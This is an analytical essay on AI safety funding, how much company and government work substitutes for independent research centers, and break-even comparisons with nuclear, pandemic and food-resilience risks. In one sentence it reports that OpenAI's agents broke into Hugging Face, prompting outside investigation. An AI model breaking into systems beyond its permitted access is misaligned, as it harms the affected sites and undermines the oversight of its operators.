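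CAISI's budget for next year is still undecided. The White House requested $27 million, and its science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year until 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The current temporary funding law runs out on December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for science agencies as unsettled.

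Not counting the new British money, the two institutes together have roughly $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what philanthropists gave in 2025. Governments now pay for some of the work outside companies, but private donors still pay for much more of it.

### Safety work inside AI companies

Safety spending inside AI companies is the least certain part of the total. A 2023 estimate put it at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture. The figure came from multiplying guesses about the size of each safety team by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover offices, equipment and other costs.

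The 2025 staff count lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at DeepMind and OpenAI. At the 2023 estimate's $400,000 to $600,000 per person, these 110 people would cost $44 million to $66 million a year. That is probably far too low, because pay at these companies has risen with competition for researchers, and experiments on the largest models can use a great deal of computing power. The true figure could well be several times higher, which would make these companies among the largest funders of AI safety. Outsiders have no good way to tell, partly because companies have no agreed line between safety research and ordinary product development.

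Their spending on AI in general is very large and much easier to see. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. In June, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was raising $85 billion to build data centers. The $1.8 billion in philanthropic safety funding expected this year is about 1% of those two sums combined.

The gap also seems to be widening. By mid-2023 Anthropic had raised a total of $1.5 billion. Its IPO alone raised 54 times that, while philanthropic funding for safety grew perhaps tenfold over a slightly longer period. This comparison overstates how quickly the whole industry's spending has risen, because Anthropic has grown unusually fast and can spend the IPO proceeds over several years, but spending on safety probably still hasn't kept pace.

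This ratio is fair evidence that safety gets less than it should and that the field's growth overstates its progress. It is weaker evidence that the next researcher would do more good on AI than on another risk. The amount of safety work needed is presumably rising, because more capable models have more abilities to test and more ways to fail, and companies release them faster. But it needn't rise in proportion to spending on AI. A method for detecting deception can work on many models, and expanding a data center to answer more customers' questions doesn't create a new research problem.

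### Money that has not arrived yet

The amounts could soon become much larger. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion a year (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Both figures depend on the value of the same few companies, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

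Both also cover giving to every cause, from global health to animal welfare. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so another $40 billion would increase giving by about 6%. It would also be 22 times the AI safety funding expected in 2026. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field's philanthropic funding would more than double.

Berger's forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic did so on November 19. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of giving from the company:

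- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the closing price on November 23.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching program would add roughly $53 billion, both at a price of $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic's filing with the stock market regulator calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding.

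The fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, but $144 billion at the $87.64 closing price a few days later. That $12 billion fall is more than six times the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in all of 2026. A serious fall in AI shares could reduce the field's future income at the same time as its current donors, some of whom also owe their wealth to technology companies, have less to give.

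None of this money will arrive immediately. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO. Donors can then leave money indefinitely in a donor-advised fund, an account for future charitable gifts. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

Very little of this money is set aside for AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers whom AI displaces. The gifts it has already announced also go mostly to other causes, including $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another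 $40 million, or 9% of the $440 million total, went to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift counts as political spending, which the new fund won't do. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million AI Resilience program equals a thousandth of the value of its 26% stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion in October.

Employees and founders may choose differently from their companies. Several have close ties to effective altruism, so some of them will probably give to AI safety. Chuzeville estimates how much they and the OpenAI Foundation might give. The model starts with about $311 billion in potential philanthropic wealth, then subtracts what the owners can't yet sell, won't pay out in a given year, or will give to other causes. In the base case, funding for strict AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays near that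 level until 2035.

Chuzeville estimates that the field could put only $0.92 billion to good use in 2028, and that about $20 billion in unspent funding would accumulate before capacity caught up in 2033. Nearly all of these numbers depend on assumptions about a handful of donors, and Chuzeville presents them as a scenario, not a forecast. The jump comes in 2028 because the model assumes that both groups of shares become easier to sell then. If the founders' stake in Anthropic were one percentage point larger or smaller, yearly funding would change by $326 million, which is more than the model's figure for the entire field in 2025.

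The idea that useful spending has a limit is more reliable than the forecast date or amount. If the limit is anywhere near $0.92 billion, even on a broader definition of AI safety, the money expected in 2026 may exceed what the field can use well. More donations would then achieve little, but an experienced researcher, or an organization able to train new ones, could achieve a great deal. The forecasts are therefore a better argument against giving more money to AI safety than against a center's staff working on it.

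### What actually replaces a center's work

All these totals include some work that a center might have done and some that it never would have. Much of what companies call safety work makes their products more useful, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and invent fewer facts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, is also one of the methods that made chatbots worth paying for. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this work, and the philosophers and risk analysts at broad-mandate centers would not have done it. It may reduce the danger from AI, but it doesn't replace the centers' work.

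Companies replace much more of the technical research that centers once did. Anthropic has done a lot of work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. DeepMind has studied goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behavior in new situations. FHI's first two technical safety researchers had few counterparts elsewhere. The field now has at least 600 researchers, many of whom have larger models to experiment on and more computing power. A center that hired two such researchers today would probably add very little, unless they worked on something the others had missed.

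Centers can also mostly leave the testing of advanced models to others, at least in Britain. AISI gets access to leading models before their release. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A small university center without that access could hardly compete.

CAISI, the American institute, replaces less of a center's work. It still tests new models, and its staff include some of the best technical researchers in Washington. But in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and neither company's documentation listed a vulnerability that CAISI had found. Its tests may inform officials, but the public and other governments can no longer read the results. If a center's contribution is public analysis that legislators and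 journalists can use, secret testing doesn't replace it, however well Congress funds the testing.

Companies also pay for outside work instead of replacing it. AISI's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for about 60 research projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. And after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. OpenAI had its own safety staff, but an outside investigation can carry more weight, so the incident created work for a nonprofit. A combined total of company and nonprofit spending doesn't show whether companies are supporting outside work or duplicating it.

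### Attention that does not become action

Public attention is an even weaker guide to how much other work replaces a center's. In 2023, when AI risk was suddenly in the news, the researcher Carl Shulman compared it with pandemics after Covid-19. That pandemic killed millions but did not end the neglect of even worse ones. Congress rejected as a low priority the Biden administration's pandemic prevention plan, which was much like the ones effective altruists had suggested, and engineered pandemics got little more attention than before. Shulman said AI safety had always had a lot of media coverage relative to the number of people working on it, and thought this might continue.

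Someone replied that Covid-19 could have helped in less visible ways. It may have drawn more people into work on pandemics, some of whom would eventually turn to the worst ones, and governments might spend more when the next pandemic arrives. The same person doubted that the rest of the world's work on AI could be worth nothing compared with that of a few hundred specialists. Shulman answered that specialists work on whole categories of activity that nobody else tries, with large effects in both biosecurity and AI, and that such work has its own curve of diminishing returns. If that is right, the relevant total for a center is the effort going into its kind of work, which could be tiny even in a field that receives billions.

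Shulman's concern was whether the attention would lead to more staff and a higher priority in government. AI safety has since done better than pandemic prevention on staff, with about 1,100 people by 2025. Governments' record is mixed. In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which few people would have predicted three years earlier. But according to Transformer, those decisions came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and CAISI's tests had little influence on them. The government still gives its own experts only about $15 million a year and no power to require anyone to follow their advice.

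So the pandemic comparison was too pessimistic about money and people, but it is still a useful warning about policy. A center that advises governments on AI can't assume its work is unnecessary just because ministers and presidents now talk about the subject.

### How much $100 million displaces

A worked example shows why substitution can count for more than the size of the field. Suppose that a center spends $2 million a year on AI, and that its work does 10 units of good if nobody else does the same thing. AI companies then add $100 million a year to their safety budgets. If d is the share of the center's contribution that would now happen without it, then:

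> good the center still adds = 10 × (1 − d)

The center could also move the same staff to another risk. The right choice depends on how much good they would do there, for which the table uses 4 units and 6 units:

| What the new company money displaces | Good the center still adds on AI | If other work is worth 4 | If other work is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the center's contribution (d = 0) | 10 | stay with AI | stay with AI |
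| Half (d = 0.5) | 5 | stay with AI | move |
| All (d = 1) | 0 | move | move |

Companies' spending on AI risk replaces none of a center's work if, for instance, it goes toward making chatbots more reliable while the center studies treaties between governments. It replaces half the value of the center's work if the companies take over its technical projects but not its equally valuable policy work. It replaces all of the center's work if the center tests models for dangerous abilities and the companies begin to run the same tests and publish the results.

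An estimate based only on the size of the field would be the same in all three cases. Adding $100 million to the 2025 total of $550 million is an 18% increase, which with logarithmic returns lowers the value of further work by about 15%, from 10 units to 8.5. That is still more than either 4 or 6, so the estimate would favor staying with AI in every case. But it is somewhat too low if companies only improve their products, and far too high if they duplicate everything the center does.

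The center's AI work could be worth more than the table suggests, because companies can drop a subject as quickly as they took it up. If there is a one-in-five chance that they will abandon their new work, the expected displacement falls from all of the center's work to 80% of it, or from half to 40%. In the first case the center adds 2 units, still too little to justify staying. In the second it adds 6, the same as the other work it could move to, so either choice is reasonable.

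The effect of company spending also depends on where the companies hire. At $600,000 a person, the 2023 estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic, $100 million would employ about 170 people, or 15% of the whole field in 2025. If most of them come from universities and nonprofits, the field grows by far fewer than 170 people, and some outside work stops. If the companies hire away the only other group studying the center's question, the center's work could become more valuable than it was before the new spending.

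d differs from one project to the next, and a center can estimate it without knowing the field's totals. It could list its AI projects from the past two years and ask whether a company, a government institute or another nonprofit would have done each one within about a year. If the answer were yes for most of them, the center would have a good reason to change course even if AI safety were still badly underfunded.

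## How neglected other catastrophic risks are, and how much more AI would have to matter

Premise 3 is that other risks are neglected enough to outweigh AI's greater importance. Testing it requires figures for global spending on those risks and estimates of how likely each one is to end in disaster. The spending figures are easy to misread because most of the money for a subject usually goes to its milder forms. A government can spend billions on flu vaccines and keeping uranium from terrorists, but almost nothing on guarding against a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible or a war fought with hundreds of warheads.

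### Nuclear war

Private funding for reducing nuclear risk has shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation, once the field's largest donor, decided in 2020 to leave, and its last grants ran out in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* cites an estimate that yearly philanthropy fell from around $50 million to around $35 million. Ben Todd, in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), put the total at perhaps $30 million. Todd still guessed that AI and the worst biological risks were more pressing than nuclear risk, but thought nuclear security would suit medium-sized donors willing to specialize.

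Later figures cover only particular funders. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy and two other donors launched a consortium with $10.2 million to give away over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) announced the winners in January 2026. Nuclear philanthropy is now perhaps $35 million to $40 million a year if all of this money is new, but the total hasn't changed if the members moved it from their own programs.

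According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the $5.4 million went to work chosen from more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the consortium funded about 8% of the work it liked. That is some evidence about what another dollar would buy, which a spending total can't provide. But "promising" is a funder's first impression of a proposal, and some of the applicants may have found money elsewhere.

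Even donors with a broad remit now give much of their money to AI projects. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a fund for all global catastrophic risks. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants totaling $1.68 million. Judging by their descriptions, about $990,000 went to projects centered on AI or on its overlap with biology and arms control. The other $690,000 went to nuclear diplomacy and research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. The fund received $8.3 million during the year, much of it late, and still had $7.5 million in December, so money was not its main constraint in 2025.

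Governments spend far more than philanthropists on nuclear issues, though mostly for purposes other than reducing risk. The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads had a budget of about $25 billion when 80,000 Hours wrote its profile. Of that, $19.8 billion was for modernizing weapons, which could raise or lower the risk of war, and about $2.5 billion was for nonproliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. 80,000 Hours guesses that all governments together spend around $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. It counts this as $1 billion after adjusting for quality, because so little of the money is aimed at preventing the largest wars. It says it is "extremely uncertain" about both numbers.

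People disagree about whether to count that money at all. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic complained that such totals include reactor safety and the upkeep of weapons. Vasco Grilo, a researcher who has written extensively about the size of catastrophic risks, replied that nonproliferation and securing nuclear materials do make nuclear war less likely. Grilo used $4 billion as a middle estimate of total spending. By that measure, losing all nuclear philanthropy would cut the field's resources by about 1%.

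The arithmetic is right, but a dollar spent guarding uranium is no substitute for a dollar spent on unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. Governments can't easily hold unofficial talks themselves, and Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to those involving the United States. Founders Pledge also argues that the damage from a nuclear war grows faster than the war's size, so the largest wars deserve much more attention than smaller ones. A center that studied how to end such a war would join a very small field within a subject that receives billions of dollars.

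### Pandemics, eruptions and asteroids

Spending on pandemics in general is also large. The main American preparedness agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, would get $3.3 billion under its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, $355 million less than in 2026. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which helps countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February.

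These sums are still well below what officials say they need. ASPR (2026) projects that if budgets stay at the level proposed for 2026, American funding for vaccines, drugs and other defenses against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats will fall $33.5 billion short over five years. The subject is therefore neglected in the sense that it gets less than it should. But this shortfall doesn't give a small center much opportunity, because a think tank can't fill a gap of nearly $7 billion a year, although it might persuade a legislature to fill some of it.

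Far less money is aimed specifically at the worst outbreaks. Coefficient Giving had given more than $260 million to biosecurity over 140 grants, according to a March 2026 copy of its biosecurity page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI and long-term risks. That is about $25 million a year over roughly ten years. Founders Pledge argues that the worst biological catastrophes, like the worst nuclear wars, would be disproportionately bad and are disproportionately neglected.

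Biosecurity is probably the subject most likely to gain from the interest in AI. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving called for proposals on engineered biological threats, citing the possibility that AI could help people develop new biological weapons. Most of Britain's new biosecurity funding is also for work that uses AI. A center that moved from AI to engineered pandemics would therefore not be moving to a subject neglected because of the AI boom.

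Asteroids are the best-funded danger relative to the risk they pose. NASA has been spending a few hundred million dollars a year on finding them and learning to deflect them. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe within a century at one in a million. His figure for a supervolcano was one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, but no comparable agency is responsible for preparing for the worldwide crop failures that would follow a very large eruption. Geologists watch individual volcanoes, and a handful of researchers work on how to feed people if sunlight is blocked.

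### How ALLFED lost half its budget

Several of those researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded it in 2017 to study how to feed humanity if a nuclear winter, volcanic eruption or industrial collapse destroyed most of the food supply. Its projects include seaweed farming, cold-tolerant crops and running cars on wood gas. Other groups study parts of the problem, but ALLFED describes itself as the only organization devoted to it.

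Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's funding for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive much less because the fund was shifting toward AI safety. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) asked the effective altruism movement for $800,000 to avoid cutting ALLFED's budget in half. That amount was about 2% of what the fund gave to AI safety in the same year.

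Denkenberger had always said that AI safety should get more money in total than food resilience. But he argued that because resilience received so little, another dollar there could do as much good as another dollar for AI safety, even if very powerful AI arrives soon. This was partly because AI could itself cause the disasters ALLFED prepares for, by making nuclear war more likely, helping someone design a pandemic, or enabling cyberattacks that shut down electricity and industry.

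Outside estimates, several of them collected by ALLFED, give this claim some support but don't settle it. Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities evaluated a project to demonstrate that food production could expand quickly in a nuclear winter. Buhl roughly estimated that the project would reduce existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point per $260 million spent, against a typical bar of $500 million. The 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, so the project could be hundreds of times better than the bar or several times worse. Nuño Sempere, another evaluator, strongly disagreed with ALLFED's own estimates but thought the case for having an organization in this area was fairly solid.

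The appeal attracted sympathetic comments and some donations, including one of about $6,000, but it did not prevent the cuts. Several teams at Open Philanthropy discussed ALLFED and decided it didn't fit their programs. ALLFED reduced its team in June, and by November it had halved its programs and staff. It then needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from large funders to keep its core team and main projects going for a year. Projects at risk without new donations included an $80,000 study of how to survive a nuclear war that also destroys industry and a $100,000 test of crops under simulated nuclear winter.

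ALLFED kept working after losing half its budget. It reported new papers on crop relocation, frozen water pipes and the loss of global industry, and started a policy project in the United States with Longview's money. It released 16 papers in 2025, having submitted 16 the year before. The number of papers is a poor measure of what the lost money had paid for, because papers take a long time to write and publish, and much of the work behind them must have come before June. It also leaves out the policy work and physical trials that ALLFED postponed.

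ALLFED's troubles were part of a wider decline in funding. In November 2025, ALLFED wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had almost stopped supporting catastrophic-risk work outside AI and the biological risks that AI increases, and that some other donors were focused on replacing American foreign aid. Todd's impression in 2024 was that at least 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risk already went to AI or to issues that follow from it.

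Florian Jehn, who led the 2025 literature review, wrote when it came out that it felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". Jehn and colleagues had found that publications grew from about 10 a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and that work on food resilience emerged as a distinct subject around 2015. But publications reflect funding granted years earlier, and every researcher on non-AI catastrophic risks whom Jehn had talked to in the previous year or so was worried about the future.

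Jehn appealed to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to put more money into such research again. He argued that if the danger from AI had not materialized in five years, it would be bad if most of the other organizations had closed. Jehn works with ALLFED and so has a stake, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A research group takes years to build and can be cheap to keep running. The $400,000 that ALLFED needed is about 0.02% of the philanthropy expected for AI safety in 2026, so a funder could accept Jehn's point and still spend nearly everything on AI.

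### The break-even calculation

In the 2023 forum debate about whether AI safety was still neglected, one participant calculated how much more important AI would have to be than biological risk to justify the difference in funding. Spending in 2022 was about $300 million on AI safety and roughly $1 billion, adjusted for quality, on preventing the worst biological disasters. On these figures, someone who thinks AI is ten times as important and tractable combined should be indifferent between the two once AI safety receives $10 billion a year, or $100 billion if the factor is 100. The participant warned that this assumes spending on biological risk stays the same, which it probably won't.

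The method uses k/R^η, the value of one more dollar in a field with resources R, where a higher η means that returns diminish faster. Two fields are equally good places for the next dollar when:

> k(AI) ÷ R(AI)^η = k(other) ÷ R(other)^η

Rearranging gives the break-even factor:

> k(AI) ÷ k(other) = (R(AI) ÷ R(other))^η

The left side is how many times as much good a dollar for AI would do as a dollar for the other risk if both fields had the same funding. With logarithmic returns (η = 1), it is AI's importance times its tractability, divided by the other risk's importance times its tractability. If AI's true advantage is greater than the break-even factor, the next dollar should go to AI.

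In the table, "all money" includes government spending, adjusted for quality. AI's total for 2026 is $1.8 billion in philanthropy plus about $100 million for the British and American institutes. The figure for biological philanthropy is based on a guess that other donors together give as much as Coefficient Giving. The figure for all work on food resilience is ALLFED's old budget. That budget was presumably about $1.6 million, since $800,000 would have saved half of it.

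| Comparison | Money for AI | Money for the other risk | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, philanthropy, 2022 | $200 million | $50 million | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Nuclear, philanthropy, 2026 | $1.8 billion | $30 million | 8 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Nuclear, all money, 2026 | $1.9 billion | $1.03 billion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Biological, all money, 2022 | $300 million | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
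| Biological, all money, 2026 | $1.9 billion | $1 billion | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Biological, philanthropy, 2026 | $1.8 billion | $50 million | 6 | 36 | 1,300 |
| Food resilience, 2026 | $1.8 billion | $1.6 million | 34 | 1,100 | 1.3 million |

Assuming logarithmic returns and counting only philanthropy, an extra dollar in 2022 was better spent on AI than on nuclear risk if AI was at least four times as important and tractable. Now AI would have to be at least 60 times as important and tractable. Most of that increase is very recent, since the factor was only 18 in 2025, when AI philanthropy was about $550 million. The factor will be well below 60 if some of the grants expected in 2026 don't arrive, or if much of the money pays for things that have little to do with AI safety.

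The model stops making sense in the last row at η = 2, where AI would have to be over a million times as important as food resilience only because food resilience is such a tiny field. Returns to a field that small may still be rising.

A center mostly contributes people, and counting people gives a smaller factor. Three of the largest nonprofits working on nuclear weapons have about 70 staff between them, and 80,000 Hours guesses that another 30 people in effective altruism work on the subject. AI safety had 1,100 people in 2025, which is 11 times the nuclear total. The true factor is probably lower, because the nuclear count leaves out universities, most think tanks and everyone in government.

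### How likely nuclear war is to end humanity

The break-even factor is of little use without an estimate of how much more AI actually matters, which depends heavily on the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Ord put this risk at one in 1,000 over a century and the equivalent risk from AI at one in ten, which makes AI 100 times as important. Grilo estimated the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about six in a trillion.

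In the comments under Todd's post, one participant complained that Ord and others think almost entirely about immediate extinction and so underestimate nuclear war. Ord replied that his working assumption gave equal weight to direct extinction and to a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers. He took collapse to be perhaps ten times as likely as direct extinction, but gave humanity a 90% chance of recovering from it, so counting collapse roughly doubled his estimate.

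Grilo was surprised that the risk from the direct route was so large. Half of one in 1,000, spread over a hundred years, is 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is 843,000 times Grilo's own figure. For volcanoes, the same calculation gave a result almost 15 million times Grilo's. Grilo asked Ord to explain how he reached his numbers, ideally by breaking them into separate factors as Grilo had done.

The evidence favors a lower figure than Ord's for direct extinction. Most extinction scenarios involve nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Scientists disagree about how cold it would get. For a war with 100 small warheads, one group of modelers expects 1 to 2 °C of cooling for several years, while a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found at most half a degree. But Luke Oman, a member of the more pessimistic group, put the chance that nobody would survive a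 very severe nuclear winter at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. 80,000 Hours thinks there is about a one in ten chance that nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If every such war caused a winter that severe, Oman's higher figure would imply a one in 100,000 chance of extinction. That is about a fiftieth of Ord's estimate for direct extinction, though still thousands of times Grilo's.

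Accepting a number as low as six in a trillion also requires great confidence in the model that produced it. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that Grilo's model is badly wrong and Ord's figure for direct extinction is right, the expected risk is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year, over 800 times the model's estimate.

If Ord is right about collapse, the dispute about direct extinction makes at most a twofold difference. If that route is negligible, the total falls by half, to one in 2,000, and AI becomes 200 times as important instead of 100. To get near Grilo's number, one must also believe, as Grilo does, that humanity would almost certainly recover from a collapse. The participant who had started the exchange thought the opposite, because survivors would have less fossil fuel and fewer other resources, their inherited blueprints would describe machines they could no longer make, and they might have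 to rebuild more than once. Ord still thought rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. Nobody has good evidence on this, since no global industrial civilization has ever collapsed.

Grilo went further, arguing that even extinction through nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species could evolve. If that takes 132 million years on average and the Earth stays habitable for another billion, the chance that it never happens is e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05%. The 132 million years is twice the time since the dinosaurs went extinct, which is very little to base a forecast on. The argument also assumes that a different species could adequately replace humanity, which many people would reject.

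Forecasters' estimates differ from both. In a 2022 tournament, the median skilled forecaster put the chance that nuclear war leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 0.07%, and the median expert put it at 0.55%. For AI, the figures were about 0.38% and 3%. The experts' estimates were about eight times as high for each risk, but both groups rated AI only about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause this outcome. They answered before AI's rapid progress since 2023 and might put the ratio higher today.

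### Which inputs decide the result

The next table compares these estimates with the break-even factors for nuclear philanthropy in 2026, assuming for now that both problems are equally tractable. One row counts expected deaths instead of existential risk. 80,000 Hours puts a person's chance of dying in a nuclear war at about 1%, and Ord's estimate for AI implies at most a 10% chance of dying because of AI, so AI is up to ten times as important by this measure.

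| Basis of the estimate | AI's importance relative to nuclear war | Better use of a dollar if η = 0.5 | If η = 1 | If η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential risk | 100 | AI | AI | nuclear |
| Forecasters and experts in 2022, near-extinction | about 5 | nuclear | nuclear | nuclear |
| Expected deaths | up to 10 | AI, narrowly | nuclear | nuclear |
| Ord on AI, Grilo on nuclear war | 170 million | AI | AI | AI |

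Counting government money changes more of these answers than anything else. With $1 billion of government spending in the nuclear total, the break-even factor is between 1.4 and 3.4, and AI comes out ahead in every row. With logarithmic returns and the forecasters' ratio of five, the result depends on whether nuclear work gets more than about $350 million. It does if more than about 3% of governments' $10 billion funds the sort of work a center or foundation would do. 80,000 Hours assumed 10%, but it chose that figure partly because it sounded reasonable, and for research on ending a large nuclear war the true share could easily be below 3%.

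Tractability matters most where the result is close. On Ord's figures, AI leads nuclear war by 100 to 60, so nuclear work would only have to be twice as tractable to reverse the order. It isn't obvious whether nuclear or AI work is easier. Philanthropists have little influence over nuclear arsenals, but people in the field have known how to run hotlines and negotiate treaties for decades, whereas no one yet knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

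The case for prioritizing engineered pandemics over AI is stronger than the case for prioritizing nuclear war, at least on Ord's numbers. *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, which makes AI only three times as important. That is far below the break-even factor of 36 for philanthropy, and below the factor of 6 that applies if returns diminish slowly. If all government money counts, the break-even factor is 1.9 and AI is slightly ahead. But 80,000 Hours has put existential biological risk at about 0.1%, and combining that with Ord's figure for AI would make AI 100 times as important, enough to put it ahead in every case except η = 2.

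Food resilience looks like a good use of a limited amount of money. If all of Ord's nuclear and volcanic risk would come through famine, and preparation could remove it as easily as safety work could remove the risk from AI, then AI would be about 90 times as important. With logarithmic returns, AI would have to be 1,100 times as important to break even, so the next dollar should go to food. That advantage would disappear once food resilience received about $20 million a year, or only $2 million if famine accounted for a tenth of that risk. On these assumptions, Denkenberger was probably right that ALLFED deserved its $800,000, but the field could not usefully take in the staff of every center that now works on AI.

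## Whether short AI timelines override neglectedness

Ord's estimates cover a hundred years, an odd period to plan for if transformative AI is only a few years away. In that case, nearly all the AI risk that anyone can still reduce falls within those few years, but only a small part of the century's nuclear risk does. Nuclear war will probably still be a danger in 2035, but by then it could be too late to do anything about AI. A center could therefore have good reason to keep working on AI even if the field is crowded.

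### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

This argument relies on Nick Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* between two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

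McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats nuclear war as a state risk, which accumulates over time, and the creation of superintelligent AI as a transition risk. Total risk jumps when the first such system appears and then stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a system with the right goals can prevent all the others. It is a big assumption that a system could prevent all other catastrophes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that it could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons, but governments might not follow its advice. AI might also arrive as a long series of increasingly powerful systems, each with its own dangers, in which case some of the risk from AI would accumulate too.

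But suppose the distinction holds. Ord estimates that nuclear war has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a century, though this figure is disputed. Spread evenly, that is one in 20,000 over five years. If transformative AI arrives within those five years and has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, it is 2,000 times as likely as nuclear war to cause one in that time, compared with 100 times over the whole century.

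The next table repeats the calculation for other dates, counting from the end of 2026, and for lower estimates of the risk from AI. The 10% estimate is Ord's. The 5% estimate is the median probability that experts gave to an extremely bad outcome in a survey McAleese cites. An earlier survey gave 18%. The 1% estimate represents a more skeptical view.

| Transition at the end of | Nuclear risk until then | AI's risk as a multiple, if 1% | If 5% | If 10% |
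|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2031 | 1 in 20,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2035 | 1 in 11,000 | 110 | 560 | 1,100 |
| 2050 | 1 in 4,200 | 42 | 210 | 420 |

If yearly spending on both risks stays level, the break-even factor of 60 for nuclear philanthropy in 2026 does not depend on the date of the transition, because a longer wait raises total spending on each risk in the same proportion. AI passes the test in every case in the table except a 1% risk in 2050.

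The table probably understates how much the date of the transition matters, because an earlier one leaves less time to prepare. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. That would put the risk at 45% for superintelligence built in 2027, 37% in 2035 and 22% in 2050. McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain, and nobody has a good way to check them.

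By these figures, a year's delay would remove one percentage point of AI risk and add a thousandth of a percentage point of nuclear risk, which may help explain why people who worry about AI often want to delay it. But a successful delay would also leave the world exposed to war and pandemics for longer, so work on those risks would become more valuable.

### How soon is soon enough?

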